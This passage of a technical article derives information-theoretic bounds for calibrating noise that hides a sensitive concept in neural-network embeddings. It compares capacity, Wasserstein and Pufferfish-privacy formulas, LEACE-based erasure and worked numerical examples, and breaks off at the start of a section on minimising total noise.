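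| Noise σ | Bound, bits | Exact leakage of the scalar channel, bits | Best attacker's accuracy | Limit from 1/2 + √(I/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 97.7% | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.486 | 84% | 91.6% |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 63% | 66.2% |
| 8.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 54.7% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 54% | 55.0% |

A budget of 0.01 bits therefore requires noise with σ of about 8.5, more than four times the distance between the class means. In 768 dimensions, hiding this gap of length 2 means adding a noise vector with a typical length of about 235.

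The accuracies in the fourth column are also upper bounds on the accuracy of any attacker who sees the full noisy representation, because step 1 of the derivation can only help the attacker. For a balanced concept in this model, a designer can use that column instead of the looser conversion from nats to accuracy. The conversion is still necessary for models where we know only the leakage bound.

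At σ = 1, the noisy value carries 0.486 bits about the concept, but the attacker's guess carries only 0.37. The rest is in the value's distance from zero, which the attacker can use to judge how reliable the guess is. A test that scores only accuracy does not measure this part of the leakage.

At σ = 0.5, the capacity formula ½ ln(1 + SNR) gives more than the 1 bit that a binary label can hold. The leakage is also limited by how much information the signal carries about the label before noise is added. In *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels*, Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu (2017) prove that on a one-dimensional channel with Gaussian noise, the leakage is always strictly below the smaller of these two limits. For a concept label with entropy h(p), the combined limit is min(h(p), ½ ln(1 + SNR)). With class means at ±1, h(p) is the smaller term once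 σ falls below 0.58.

### How much the Gaussian approximation costs

The derivation replaces a two-point signal by a Gaussian of the same variance, and the table shows that this costs little except when the noise is weak. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, found an identity that explains why. Scale the signal to variance 1, let s be the SNR, and let mmse(s) be the smallest mean squared error with which anyone can estimate the signal from its noisy version. They proved that, for every input distribution with finite variance,

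dI/ds = ½ mmse(s).

Leakage thus grows as the noise shrinks, at a rate that depends on the best estimator's remaining error. This gives another proof of the bound. The best estimator's error is at most that of the best linear estimator, which is 1/(1 + s), and integrating ½/(1 + s) from 0 to the SNR gives ½ ln(1 + SNR). The leakage equals this bound only if the best estimator is linear, as it is for a Gaussian signal.

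A linear estimate is nearly the best for a two-point signal too when the noise is strong. When the noise is weak, an attacker does much better by rounding to the nearest class mean, and the bound overestimates the information revealed. Guo and colleagues also expand the information in powers of the SNR and find that the shape of the signal affects only the terms from the fourth power up. For a balanced binary label, the leading term of the gap between the bound and the exact value is SNR⁴/12, or about 0.00001 nats at σ = 3.

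Replacing the bound with the exact formula therefore saves a designer almost no noise. Guruswami reports that a two-point signal carries half a bit at σ = 0.9787, compared with σ = 1 for a Gaussian signal, so the exact calculation allows 4% less noise variance for a half-bit budget. For a budget of 0.01 bits, the saving is less than one part in a million. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) proves more generally that noise sized by treating a non-Gaussian output as Gaussian is always more than necessary. The excess is too small to matter for a balanced concept with a small budget.

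### Rare concepts

The factor p(1−p) makes the prescribed noise smaller for rare concepts, which can mislead a designer who uses the same budget for every concept. Calmon and colleagues give the example of a signal that equals a with probability 1/a² and is otherwise zero. Its average power is 1 for every a, so the capacity formula always gives the same bound. But as a grows, the two values move far apart compared with the noise, and almost all of the signal's information gets through. The bound still holds because a rare event has so little entropy to leak.

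With a budget of 0.01 nats, the formula gives σ = 3.5‖Δ‖ for a balanced concept, and an attacker on the scalar channel reaches an AUROC of 0.58. For a concept that 1% of people have, it gives only σ = 0.7‖Δ‖, and the AUROC is 0.84. The rare label's entropy is 0.056 nats, so the same budget allows 18% of it to leak, compared with 1.4% for the balanced label. Limiting the leak to 1.4% for the rare label too requires σ = 2.5‖Δ‖ and reduces the AUROC to 0.61. For an attribute such as a rare disease, a designer should therefore set the budget as a fraction of h(p) and also check the ratio ‖Δ‖/σ, which determines how well an attacker can identify the people who have it.

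### Sizing the noise from the total variance

The noise-sizing formula depends on the one-direction model because the attacker subtracts the residual in step 1. A similar argument without that step gives a bound for any representation with finite variance, but this bound requires much more noise.

Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, prove such a bound within a framework in which a designer specifies the secrets, the information that is already public, and the data distributions that an attacker might consider plausible. Their version of the framework requires the mutual information between each secret and the released output, given the public information, to be at most ε for every such distribution. Applied to a representation with no public information and one known distribution, their theorem for Gaussian noise requires

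σ² ≥ Σⱼ Var(Hⱼ) / (d(e^{2ε/d} − 1)),

where the sum runs over the d activations. The proof applies the maximum-entropy argument to the whole vector H + N. Its entropy is at most that of a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, and that entropy is largest, for a given total variance, when the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Its entropy given the secret is at least that of the noise alone.

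The formula doesn't depend on which concept is secret, because it limits the information about H as a whole. The same limit therefore applies to every property of the input, including properties nobody thought of. This requires a lot of noise. For 768 activations with variance 1 and a budget of 0.05 nats, the noise needs a variance of about 7,700, or a standard deviation 88 times that of each activation. For the same budget, the concept formula requires a variance of 9.5 if the concept lies along one direction with class means at ±1.

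Nuradha and Goldfeld note that their noise variance grows linearly with the dimension. As a partial remedy, they suggest projecting the representation onto a few directions before adding the noise. With ten perpendicular directions and uncorrelated activations of variance 1, the noise variance falls to about 100 for the same budget, but the recipient gets ten noisy numbers instead of 768.

*GRIP* (2026), a recent reasoning system, uses the capacity formula this way to limit all the information that passes through a narrow channel. It compresses a span of text to d = 4 numbers and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 1 to each. From the formula (d/2) log(1 + P/σ²), where P is the signal power, the paper estimates a limit of about 2 to 4 bits per reasoning step. That is a tight limit on the content of a passage, but it would not hide a binary concept, which takes at most one bit. A limit on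 total information protects a concept only if the limit is well below the entropy of the label.

### Whether natural variation can count as noise

Step 1 of the derivation gives the attacker R, which a real attacker would not be given. The variation within each class makes the classes harder to tell apart even before the designer adds noise, so ignoring that variation seems wasteful.

In one dimension with Gaussian classes of equal variance, the designer can count this variation in full. If R is Gaussian with variance w, then R + N is Gaussian with variance w + σ², and the derivation works with R + N in place of N. The noise that the designer has to add falls by exactly w:

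σ² ≥ p(1−p)Δ²/(e^{2ε} − 1) − w.

If the right-hand side is negative, no added noise is necessary. Nuradha and Goldfeld give an equivalent corollary, with the right-hand side written as (total variance − e^{2ε} · within-class variance)/(e^{2ε} − 1).

Suppose the class means are again at ±1 (so the between-class variance is 1), the within-class variance is 4, and the budget is 0.05 nats. The three formulas then give very different amounts of noise.

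| Basis for sizing the noise | Noise variance | Leakage once the spread counts, nats | Best attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance (5) | 47.5 | 0.010 | 55.5% |
| Concept signal alone (1) | 9.5 | 0.036 | 60.7% |
| Concept signal, with within-class variance credited | 5.5 | 0.050 | 62.7% |

All three meet the budget, but the formula based on total variance adds almost nine times as much noise variance as necessary. It counts within-class variation as part of the signal to be hidden, even though that variation helps hide the concept.

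*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) had already used the same subtraction for a stricter guarantee. The probability of any set of outputs under one value of the secret must be at most a fixed multiple of its probability under another value, plus a small allowance. The noise variance is the amount that the standard Gaussian mechanism of differential privacy prescribes for the gap between the conditional means, minus the conditional variance of the output given the secret. In the example above, a multiple of e ≈ 2.72 and an allowance of 0.01 require a noise variance of 34.6 after the subtraction. This guarantee needs more noise than the bound on mutual information because it limits the evidence from nearly every individual output, while mutual information averages over outputs.

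When the required noise depends on more than a difference of means, there may be no simple formula to solve for it. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy with Gaussian-based Priors* (2026) uses Gaussian priors and measures privacy by the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. This divergence never increases as the noise grows, so a binary search finds the smallest sufficient noise variance.

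#### Classes that are not Gaussian

Whether the full credit is justified depends on the shape of the classes, not just their variance. Suppose the residual takes only the values −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, equally often, while the concept still adds −1 or +1. The within-class variance is 200, so the one-dimensional formula gives zero added noise. But without added noise, an attacker can always tell what the concept added, because every observed value is one above or one below a multiple of ten. For example, 11 and −9 are each one above, so the concept added 1.

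Nuradha and Goldfeld's general theorem avoids this error by crediting the *entropy power* of the classes instead of their variance. The entropy power of H within a class is the variance per direction of the isotropic Gaussian that has the same differential entropy. For a Gaussian variable in one dimension it equals the variance, and for any other variable it is smaller. The proof uses the entropy power inequality, according to which the entropy power of a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers. If A is the total variance of the activations and B the entropy power given the secret, the theorem requires

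σ² ≥ (A − d e^{2ε/d} B) / (d(e^{2ε/d} − 1)),

or no noise if this is negative. A residual with only five possible values has a differential entropy of minus infinity and an entropy power of zero. The theorem itself excludes this case, and without any credit its formula reduces to the one based on total variance.

For classes that are only roughly Gaussian, taking the credit can lead to more noise than ignoring it. Uniform classes with the same variance of 4 as the Gaussian classes in the table have an entropy power of 2.81. For them, the theorem gives a noise variance of 18.0, nearly twice the 9.5 that the concept formula gives with no credit. This happens because the theorem starts from the total variance of 5 and offsets the within-class part only through the entropy power. Any shortfall is divided by e^{2ε} − 1, which is about 0.105 here. In one dimension, the theorem improves on the concept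 formula only if the entropy power exceeds e^{−2ε} times the within-class variance. This threshold is about 90% of the within-class variance for a budget of 0.05 nats and 99% for 0.005 nats. If the one-direction model holds, both results are valid, and the designer can use whichever gives less noise.

#### Representations with many activations

In a representation with many activations, the attacker can use some of them to predict the residual in others. Only the part of the variation along the concept direction that the attacker cannot predict in this way counts as noise. Zhang and colleagues note that for vector outputs the adjustment should use the conditional covariance matrix instead of the variance. If R is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ_R, we can treat R + N as the noise in the general formula, which gives

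SNR = p(1−p) Δᵀ(Σ_R + σ²I)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. The effective noise is the variance along the concept direction that remains after the best prediction from all the perpendicular directions.

In the example with a within-class variance of 4, the credit shrinks if a second activation contains the same residual but no trace of the concept. Without added noise, the attacker can subtract one activation from the other and recover the concept exactly, although the first activation alone would allow only 69% accuracy. With independent noise on both activations, the subtraction is imperfect, and a budget of 0.05 nats requires a noise variance of 7.0, so the credit falls from 4 to 2.5.

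If 100 other activations contain copies of the residual, the attacker can average them to remove most of their noise, so the required variance rises to 9.4, almost the full 9.5. A designer who considered only the first activation would add a variance of 5.5 and leak 0.083 nats, well over the budget.

A cautious designer could count only the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_R as extra noise. This eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the residual varies least, so the effective noise is at least σ² plus this eigenvalue, whatever the concept direction. But if one activation is a linear combination of the others, the smallest eigenvalue is zero.

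The formula also assumes that the residual is Gaussian, which samples cannot prove in 768 dimensions. If the residual is not Gaussian, the formula can be wrong even with the correct covariance matrix, as in the five-value example. A deterministic language model has the same problem in principle, because a finite number of possible texts gives a finite number of embeddings. Their distribution therefore has no density, and its entropy power is zero.

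Side knowledge also reduces the credit. Someone who knows a person's profession and has read their other writing can predict part of R, and that part no longer hides anything. The formula based on the concept signal alone avoids this problem because its derivation already assumes the attacker knows all of R. In the one-dimensional example, this extra protection requires raising the standard deviation of the added noise from 2.3 to 3.1.

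## When the concept is not confined to one direction

The capacity bound ½ ln(1 + SNR) requires the concept to shift every representation by the same vector and to change nothing else. In a trained network, a property correlated with the concept may have its own direction, or the concept may change the spread of the activations instead of their average. The activations can then still reveal the concept, however much noise is added along the concept direction.

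### Two representations that defeat noise in one direction

Suppose a representation has two activations, and the concept label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first activation is +1 if Z = 1 and −1 if Z = 0. The second encodes a binary task label Y in the same way, and Y agrees with Z for 90% of inputs. A designer treats the first activation as the concept direction and adds noise only to it. However strong this noise is, an attacker can read Y from the second activation, guess that Z has the same value, and be right 90% of the time. The leakage is therefore at least I(Z; Y) = 1 − h(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits, where h is the binary entropy function.

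Adding the noise along the concept gap, the difference (2, 1.6) between the class means, is even worse. This noise does not change 1.6 times the first activation minus 2 times the second. That quantity is −3.6 or 0.4 when Z = 0 and −0.4 or 3.6 when Z = 1, so an attacker who computes it always knows Z. The best single direction is the diagonal (1, 1), where strong noise leaves only the difference between the activations. That difference is zero when the labels agree and reveals Z when they don't, so 0.1 bits still leak.

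Whether the 0.53 bits count as a failure depends on what the recipient is allowed to know. Any release that lets the recipient determine Y reveals at least I(Z; Y) bits about Z. He and colleagues call this *imputation* and distinguish it from *conditional leakage*, the information about Z that the representation adds among inputs with the same Y. In the example, predicting Z from Y alone gives an AUROC of 0.9, and strong noise on the first activation eliminates the conditional leakage.

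Auditors can easily confuse overall leakage with leakage within each task class. In the chest X-ray study, an attacker who saw only the embeddings after LEACE did worse at detecting a chest tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. The embeddings still revealed the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, but an auditor comparing only those two scores might conclude that they added nothing. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also fitted separate linear probes within each task class after erasure, and found that low linear leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

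In the other example, the class means are equal. One activation has a normal distribution with mean zero in both classes, but its variance is 1 if Z = 0 and 9 if Z = 1. The concept gap is zero, so the noise-sizing formula gives a noise level of zero. But an attacker who guesses Z = 1 whenever the activation is more than 1.57 away from zero is right 74% of the time. The activation leaks 0.19 nats of information about Z. If the class means also differ in some other activation, adding noise to that one does not reduce the 0.19 nats.

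### A bound from the distance between the classes

A general bound must account for every difference between the two class distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* W2 does this by measuring how far the probability mass of one class must move to reproduce the other. A *coupling* of the two distributions pairs points a₁ from the class Z = 1 with points a₀ from the class Z = 0, and W2² is the smallest average of ‖a₁ − a₀‖² over all couplings. If the concept shifts every representation by Δ, the best coupling pairs each point with its shifted copy, and W2 = ‖Δ‖.

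Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of H + N in the two classes, where N is isotropic noise of variance σ², and let M = pP₁ + (1−p)P₀ be their mixture. D(P‖Q) denotes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Deriving the bound takes three steps.

1. The mutual information is the average divergence of the classes from their mixture: I(Z; H + N) = p D(P₁‖M) + (1−p) D(P₀‖M).
2. Divergence is convex in its second argument, so D(P₁‖M) ≤ (1−p) D(P₁‖P₀) and D(P₀‖M) ≤ p D(P₀‖P₁). Hence I(Z; H + N) ≤ p(1−p) [D(P₁‖P₀) + D(P₀‖P₁)].
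3. Each of these two divergences is at most W2²/(2σ²).

Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, proved the inequality in step 3 to bound the gap between a learning algorithm's training error and its test error. They use any coupling to pair points a₁ with points a₀, and write P₁ and P₀ as averages, over these pairs, of Gaussians centred at a₁ and a₀. The two Gaussians in a pair have the same variance σ², so the divergence between them is ‖a₁ − a₀‖²/(2σ²). Because divergence is jointly convex, the divergence between P₁ and P₀ is at most the average of this quantity over the pairs. The coupling that minimizes the average gives the bound W2²/(2σ²).

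Together, the steps give

I(Z; H + N) ≤ p(1−p) W2²/σ².

For a concept with more than two classes, the same argument gives the sum of P(z)P(z′)W2²/σ² over all pairs of classes, with a separate W2 for each pair.

#### Noise with a different strength in each direction

For noise with covariance matrix Σ, the divergence between two Gaussians is ½(a₁ − a₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a₁ − a₀), and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bound becomes

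I(Z; H + N) ≤ p(1−p) · E[(a₁ − a₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a₁ − a₀)],

where the average is over any coupling the designer likes, and the best one gives the smallest bound. A difference between paired points counts for little where the noise is strong and for a lot where it is weak.

The bound is infinite if paired points differ in any direction without noise. A designer can avoid this only by pairing points that agree exactly in all such directions, which is impossible if the class distributions differ there. In the example with the task label, the second activation is +1 for 90% of one class and 10% of the other. If it has no noise, every coupling must pair some points that differ in it, so the bound is infinite however much noise the designer adds to the first activation. The true leakage is finite because a balanced label holds only one bit, but the infinite bound correctly indicates that more noise on the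 first activation won't solve the problem.

#### Halving the required noise

For a pure shift, W2² = ‖Δ‖² and the bound equals the SNR. At low SNR, this is about twice the capacity bound, which is close to SNR/2. The argument from the one-direction case, which assumes the attacker is given the residual, removes this factor of two.

Draw a pair (a₁, a₀) from the coupling, independently of Z, and let H be a₁ if Z = 1 and a₀ if Z = 0. This produces the correct distribution of H in each class. Now tell the attacker the pair. It says nothing about Z by itself, so this can only increase the leakage to I(Z; H + N | pair). Once the attacker knows the pair, the concept moves H between two known points, which is the one-direction channel with a gap of ‖a₁ − a₀‖. Averaging the capacity bound over pairs, and using the concavity of the logarithm, gives

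I(Z; H + N) ≤ ½ ln(1 + p(1−p) W2²/σ²).

This is the earlier capacity bound with W2 in place of ‖Δ‖. It is always less than half the divergence-based bound, and for a budget of ε nats it requires

σ² = p(1−p) W2²/(e^{2ε} − 1).

Each pair can also contribute at most h(p), the entropy of the label, so a few very distant pairs cannot make the average arbitrarily large.

### How tight the bounds are

In the unequal-variance example, the best coupling pairs each value x of the narrow class with 3x in the wide class, so W2² is the average of (2x)², which is 4. Two classes at exactly −1 and +1 also have W2² = 4. The bounds are therefore the same in both cases, but the true leakages differ. All values below are in nats, for a balanced label.

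| Noise σ | p(1−p)W2²/σ² | ½ ln(1 + p(1−p)W2²/σ²) | True leakage, means at ±1 | True leakage, variances 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.00036 |

For the shifted means, the logarithmic bound is almost exact. For the unequal variances at σ = 10, the logarithmic bound is 14 times the true leakage and the divergence-based bound is 28 times. These ratios grow with the noise, because the true leakage falls roughly as 4/σ⁴ while the bounds fall only as 1/σ². A noise variance of about 15 is enough to keep the leakage at 0.01 nats, but the logarithmic bound requires about 50 and the divergence-based bound requires 100.

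The excess noise comes from assuming that the attacker knows the pair of values. Someone who knew that the value was either 2 or 6 could identify the class even through moderate noise. A real attacker doesn't know this, and sees two wide, overlapping distributions with the same centre. When the designer knows that the classes differ mainly in their spread, a direct calculation can therefore show that much less noise is enough. The Wasserstein bound is for cases where the designer doesn't know how the classes differ.

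#### Measuring the distance

Besides p and the noise, the bound depends only on W2, which is much harder to estimate than the concept gap. Suppose 768 independent activations are standard normal in both classes, so the true distance is zero. If the designer draws 5,000 embeddings from each class and matches them as closely as possible, the average squared distance between partners will still be over 1,000, because no two points are close together in so many dimensions. The error is on the safe side on average, because W2² is a convex function of the two distributions. But for a budget of 0.05 nats, it would lead the designer to add noise with a variance of at least 2,400 to embeddings that reveal nothing about the concept.

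A formula based on means and covariance matrices needs far fewer samples. When both classes are Gaussian and the same axes diagonalise their covariance matrices, W2² is ‖Δ‖² plus the sum of squared differences between their standard deviations along those axes. If the classes aren't Gaussian, the Gaussian formula gives only a lower bound on W2², so a designer who relies on it may add too little noise.

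If the designer's model of the class distributions is slightly wrong, the bound degrades gradually. By the triangle inequality, if each true class distribution is within a Wasserstein distance η of its model, the true W2 between the classes exceeds the modelled W2 by at most 2η.

### Pufferfish privacy

Privacy researchers also size noise by the distance between distributions, but usually to meet a stricter standard. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's original version of the *Pufferfish* framework, which Nuradha and Goldfeld adapted to mutual information, the designer specifies plausible data distributions and pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. A release is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every such pair, every plausible distribution and every possible output,

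e^{−ε} ≤ P(output | one secret) / P(output | the other secret) ≤ e^{ε}.

An observer's odds between the two secrets can therefore change by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the output. For the biographies, the secrets are "woman" and "man", and the data distributions describe each group's embeddings.

Differential privacy, which hides a single record in a database, is a special case in which the records are independent, and it is less suitable when they are correlated. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2017) gives the example of publishing the number of flu cases in a group of people who infect each other. Noise that hides one person's record does not hide that person's flu status, because the infection also shows up in the other records. Treating the whole group as one record hides the status but adds more noise than necessary.

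Their mechanism was the first that works in every Pufferfish setting. For each pair of secrets, it compares the output distributions under the two secrets and computes W∞, the farthest any probability mass must move to turn one into the other when the mass is moved to keep that distance as small as possible. It takes the largest W∞ over all pairs and plausible data distributions, and adds Laplace noise with scale W∞/ε. The Laplace density falls exponentially with distance, so moving its centre by at most W∞ changes the density anywhere by at most a factor of e^ε.

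The paper's worked example has four people, and the number of infections is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.15, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1. The distribution is shifted upwards if Alice has the flu, compared with if she doesn't. In the best coupling of these two conditional distributions, 15% of the probability mass stays in place, 60% moves by one case and 25% moves by two. The largest move is two cases, so W∞ = 2, while group differential privacy must allow for a difference of 4.

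#### From the largest distance to an average one

W∞ depends on the most distant pairs, however rare they are. It is also hard to compute because the minimisation is not convex. *Kantorovich Mechanism for Pufferfish Privacy* (Ding, 2022) solved the computational problem for single numbers by showing that the coupling that minimises the average distance also minimises the largest one. A designer can find this coupling just by matching the two distributions quantile by quantile.

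*Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to Gaussian noise and vectors of any dimension. It limits the Rényi divergence of order α between the output distributions under the two secrets. This divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as α approaches 1, and it depends more on the most revealing outputs as α grows. Gaussian noise of variance αW∞²/(2ε) keeps the divergence at or below ε. The paper also proposes ignoring a part of the distribution with a small probability δ, so that rare extreme values no longer determine how much noise is needed.

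Two mechanisms from 2026, both for single numbers, reduce the noise by averaging over the coupling. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps Laplace noise and the strict guarantee for every output. The W∞ mechanism requires exp(distance/scale) ≤ e^ε for every pair in the coupling, but the paper proves that it is enough for this exponential to average at most e^ε over each point's partners. This always adds less noise than the W∞ mechanism, and the reported improvement in the usefulness of the data is 47% to 87% on three real datasets.

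Ding, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *α-Wasserstein Mechanism for Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, average over the whole coupling. Gaussian noise of variance σ² meets their Rényi guarantee if

E[exp(α(α−1)(x − x′)²/(2σ²))] ≤ e^{(α−1)ε},

where x and x′ are paired values. On census, heart disease and student records, this took significantly less noise than the W∞ formula. One of their tests hid a person's sex in the census data while releasing the person's capital losses. As α approaches 1, the condition becomes W2²/(2σ²) ≤ ε, which is the inequality that Lugosi and Neu proved. For very large α, only the largest distance matters, and the condition becomes the W∞ formula.

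The flu example shows what the averaging saves, with ε = 1.

| Noise | Basis for sizing it | Guarantee | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Size of the group | Every output | 32 |
| Laplace | W∞ | Every output | 8 |
| Laplace | Average over each point's partners | Every output | 5.7 |
| Gaussian | W∞ | Rényi, α = 2 | 4 |
| Gaussian | Average over the coupling | Rényi, α = 2 | 2.1 |

#### What a designer has to assume

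A Pufferfish guarantee depends on which data distributions the designer treats as plausible. Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed that if this class contains every distribution, no mechanism gives both privacy and useful output. Song and colleagues proved a bound on how much privacy is lost against an attacker whose belief is outside the class. If, once the secret is fixed, the attacker's probabilities are all within a factor of e^κ of those under some distribution in the class, the privacy parameter rises from ε to at most ε + 2κ. This condition is demanding for embeddings, because κ is infinite if the attacker's belief allows even one embedding that the designer's model rules out. Pierquin and colleagues weaken the requirement by measuring closeness with a Rényi divergence of finite order.

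Summing the ε values of several Pufferfish releases computed from the same data also does not always give a valid overall guarantee.

### Average guarantees and guarantees for every output

Mutual information averages over outputs and over people, so it can be tiny even when a few people have no protection. Suppose one activation is 0 for every man and for 999 out of 1,000 women, and 100 for the remaining woman. Without noise, it leaks only 0.00035 nats, which is below any budget considered so far. Yet anyone who sees the value 100 knows for certain that the person is a woman.

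The W∞ formula has the opposite problem. For α = 2 and ε = 1, it prescribes σ = 100 because of that one woman in 1,000. Averaging over the coupling reduces this to σ = 37, which still protects such women well, since an output of 100 raises the odds that the person is a woman by only about 4%. But if the designer ignores a part of the distribution with probability 0.001, as the approximate version allows, the prescribed noise falls to zero and these women lose their protection.

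The strict guarantee implies the average one. Nuradha and Goldfeld show that ε-Pufferfish privacy keeps the mutual information at or below ε. They also show that, under certain conditions, a bound on mutual information implies a weaker guarantee that allows some probability δ of failure. For a balanced binary concept, the accuracy limit from Pinsker's inequality gives one such guarantee. With I nats of leakage, the probability of any set of outputs differs between the two classes by at most √(2I). For 0.01 nats this limit is 0.14, which is too large to guarantee that any particular person's output will reveal little.

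If the class means differ, Gaussian noise cannot meet the strict standard at any strength. With means at ±1 and σ = 10, the leakage is only 0.005 nats, but observing an output y multiplies the odds of Z = 1 by exp(y/50), which has no upper limit. An output of 30 raises the probability of Z = 1 from 50% to about 65%, though outputs at least that far from zero occur only about 0.3% of the time. Laplace noise keeps this factor bounded because its tails are heavier.

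The appropriate guarantee depends on the harm. If the concern is a company inferring gender for a whole database of biographies, the average is a reasonable measure because it limits the accuracy of every such attempt. If exposing even one patient's diagnosis would be serious, a designer needs a guarantee for every output, or at least a Rényi guarantee with α well above 1.

### Applying LEACE before adding noise

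Much of the distance between the classes may come from the difference in their means. The squared distance splits exactly into two parts,

W2² = ‖Δ‖² + (W2 between the classes after centring both at zero)²,

and LEACE removes the first part without noise. If the one-direction model holds exactly, LEACE removes all the information. Its linear map sends Δ to zero, so m + ZΔ + R becomes a function of R alone, which is independent of Z. A designer can't verify that independence from samples, and noise sized for the remaining distance covers the case where it fails.

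In the example with the correlated task label, LEACE sets the first activation to zero and subtracts 0.8 times its old value from the second. The second activation is then 0.2 for 90% of the inputs with Z = 1 and −1.8 for the other 10%, while for inputs with Z = 0 it is −0.2 or 1.8. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear probe beats a constant guess. But the four values are all different, so an attacker who knows them can still recover Z every time, and the erasure has not reduced the mutual information.

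The subtraction has made the information much easier to hide, though. W2² falls from 7.2 to 0.64, because most of the points are now only 0.4 away from a partner in the other class. For a budget of 0.05 nats, the required noise variance falls from 17 to 1.5. The first activation is now constant, so the bound stays finite even if no noise is added to it. But the subtraction also weakens the signal for Y, which reduces task performance.

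LEACE does not reduce the noise needed when the class means are already equal. In the unequal-variance example it changes nothing, so W2² remains 4. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) maps the points of the two classes onto each other exactly, which brings W2 to zero and makes noise unnecessary. Real embeddings seem to retain a lot of information about the concept after LEACE, as He and colleagues found with their neural-network attacker, so hiding what remains may require a lot of noise.

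Some evidence supports treating the linear part separately. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection that matches the classes' full distributions, not only their means. The standard version had difficulty removing strong linear signals, which also made its nonlinear erasure worse. A version that works in successive stages did better.

A designer who combines LEACE with noise has to measure the remaining distance on data not used to fit LEACE, since the class means agree exactly only on the fitting data. The designer also has to measure it after the erasure. LEACE is in general an oblique projection, which can stretch distances in the directions it keeps, so W2 may increase if the original gap was small.

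#### When the recipient will know the task label

LEACE can be the wrong first step if the recipient will know Y. Among inputs with Y = 1 in the example, those with Z = 1 are at 0.2 after the erasure and those with Z = 0 are at 1.8, so even a linear probe can separate them. He et al. prove that when the task label and the concept are correlated, no release can give the two concept classes equal means both overall and within each task class unless it also loses all linear information about the task.

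The reason fits in one line. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean released vectors for Y = 1 and Y = 0. If the means within each task class do not depend on Z, the overall difference between the concept classes is

[P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)] · (μ₁ − μ₀).

When the labels are correlated, the first factor is not zero, so the product vanishes only if μ₁ = μ₀.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the differences between concept classes within each task class. In the example, it would delete the first activation and keep the second, leaving only the 0.53 bits that Y itself reveals. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the linear task performance lost with LEACE, while conditional leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Its guarantee is also only linear and holds only on the fitting data. To bound leakage outside that guarantee, a designer can compute W2 separately within each task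 class and size the noise for I(Z; H + N | Y), replacing p(1−p)W2² with the average of p_y(1−p_y)W2² over task classes.

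## Shaping the noise across directions

A representation usually varies much more in some directions than in others, so adjusting the noise strength for each direction can meet the same budget with less total noise than using equal strength everywhere. Calibrating this noise requires a capacity bound that uses full covariance matrices instead of single variances.

Let S be the covariance matrix of the representation H, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the Gaussian noise N. The derivation has the same steps as in one dimension.

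1. For someone who knows H, only the noise in H + N is uncertain, so I(H; H + N) = ent(H + N) − ent(N).
2. The noise is Gaussian, so ent(N) = ½ ln det(2πeΣ).
3. H + N has covariance S + Σ. A Gaussian has the largest entropy of all variables with a given covariance, so ent(H + N) ≤ ½ ln det(2πe(S + Σ)).

The factors of 2πe cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

I(H; H + N) ≤ ½ ln det(I + SΣ⁻¹),

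where the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. Xiao and Devadas (2023), in *PAC Privacy*, state this bound for the output of any deterministic computation.

The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular directions along which the components of H are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues λⱼ are the variances along them. If the noise covariance has the same eigenvectors, with variances σⱼ² along them, the bound is a sum of one-dimensional capacities, ½ Σⱼ ln(1 + λⱼ/σⱼ²).

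### Which covariance to use

When S is the covariance of the whole representation, the log-determinant bound limits the leakage of every concept, as the earlier bound from total variance did. But it also limits what the legitimate recipient can learn by the same amount. A budget of 0.005 nats limits every attacker to at most 55% accuracy on a balanced concept and the recipient to at most 55% on a balanced task label.

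To treat the two differently, the designer has to put only the concept into S. Let μ_z be the mean representation of class z and μ the overall mean. The *between-class covariance* is

S_B = Σ_z P(z) (μ_z − μ)(μ_z − μ)ᵀ.

If the classes differ only by shifts, we can give the attacker the residual, as in the one-direction derivation. That leaves the class mean plus noise, so I(Z; H + N) ≤ ½ ln det(I + S_B Σ⁻¹). For a concept with k classes, S_B has at most k − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. With two classes, S_B equals p(1−p)ΔΔᵀ, and the bound reduces to the earlier ½ ln(1 + p(1−p)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

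Without the shift assumption, the formula with S_B can be badly wrong, as in the earlier example of two classes with equal means and variances of 1 and 9. Using the overall variance of 5 there gives a valid but loose bound. With noise of σ = 3, the bound is 0.22 nats, eleven times the true value.

### The least total noise

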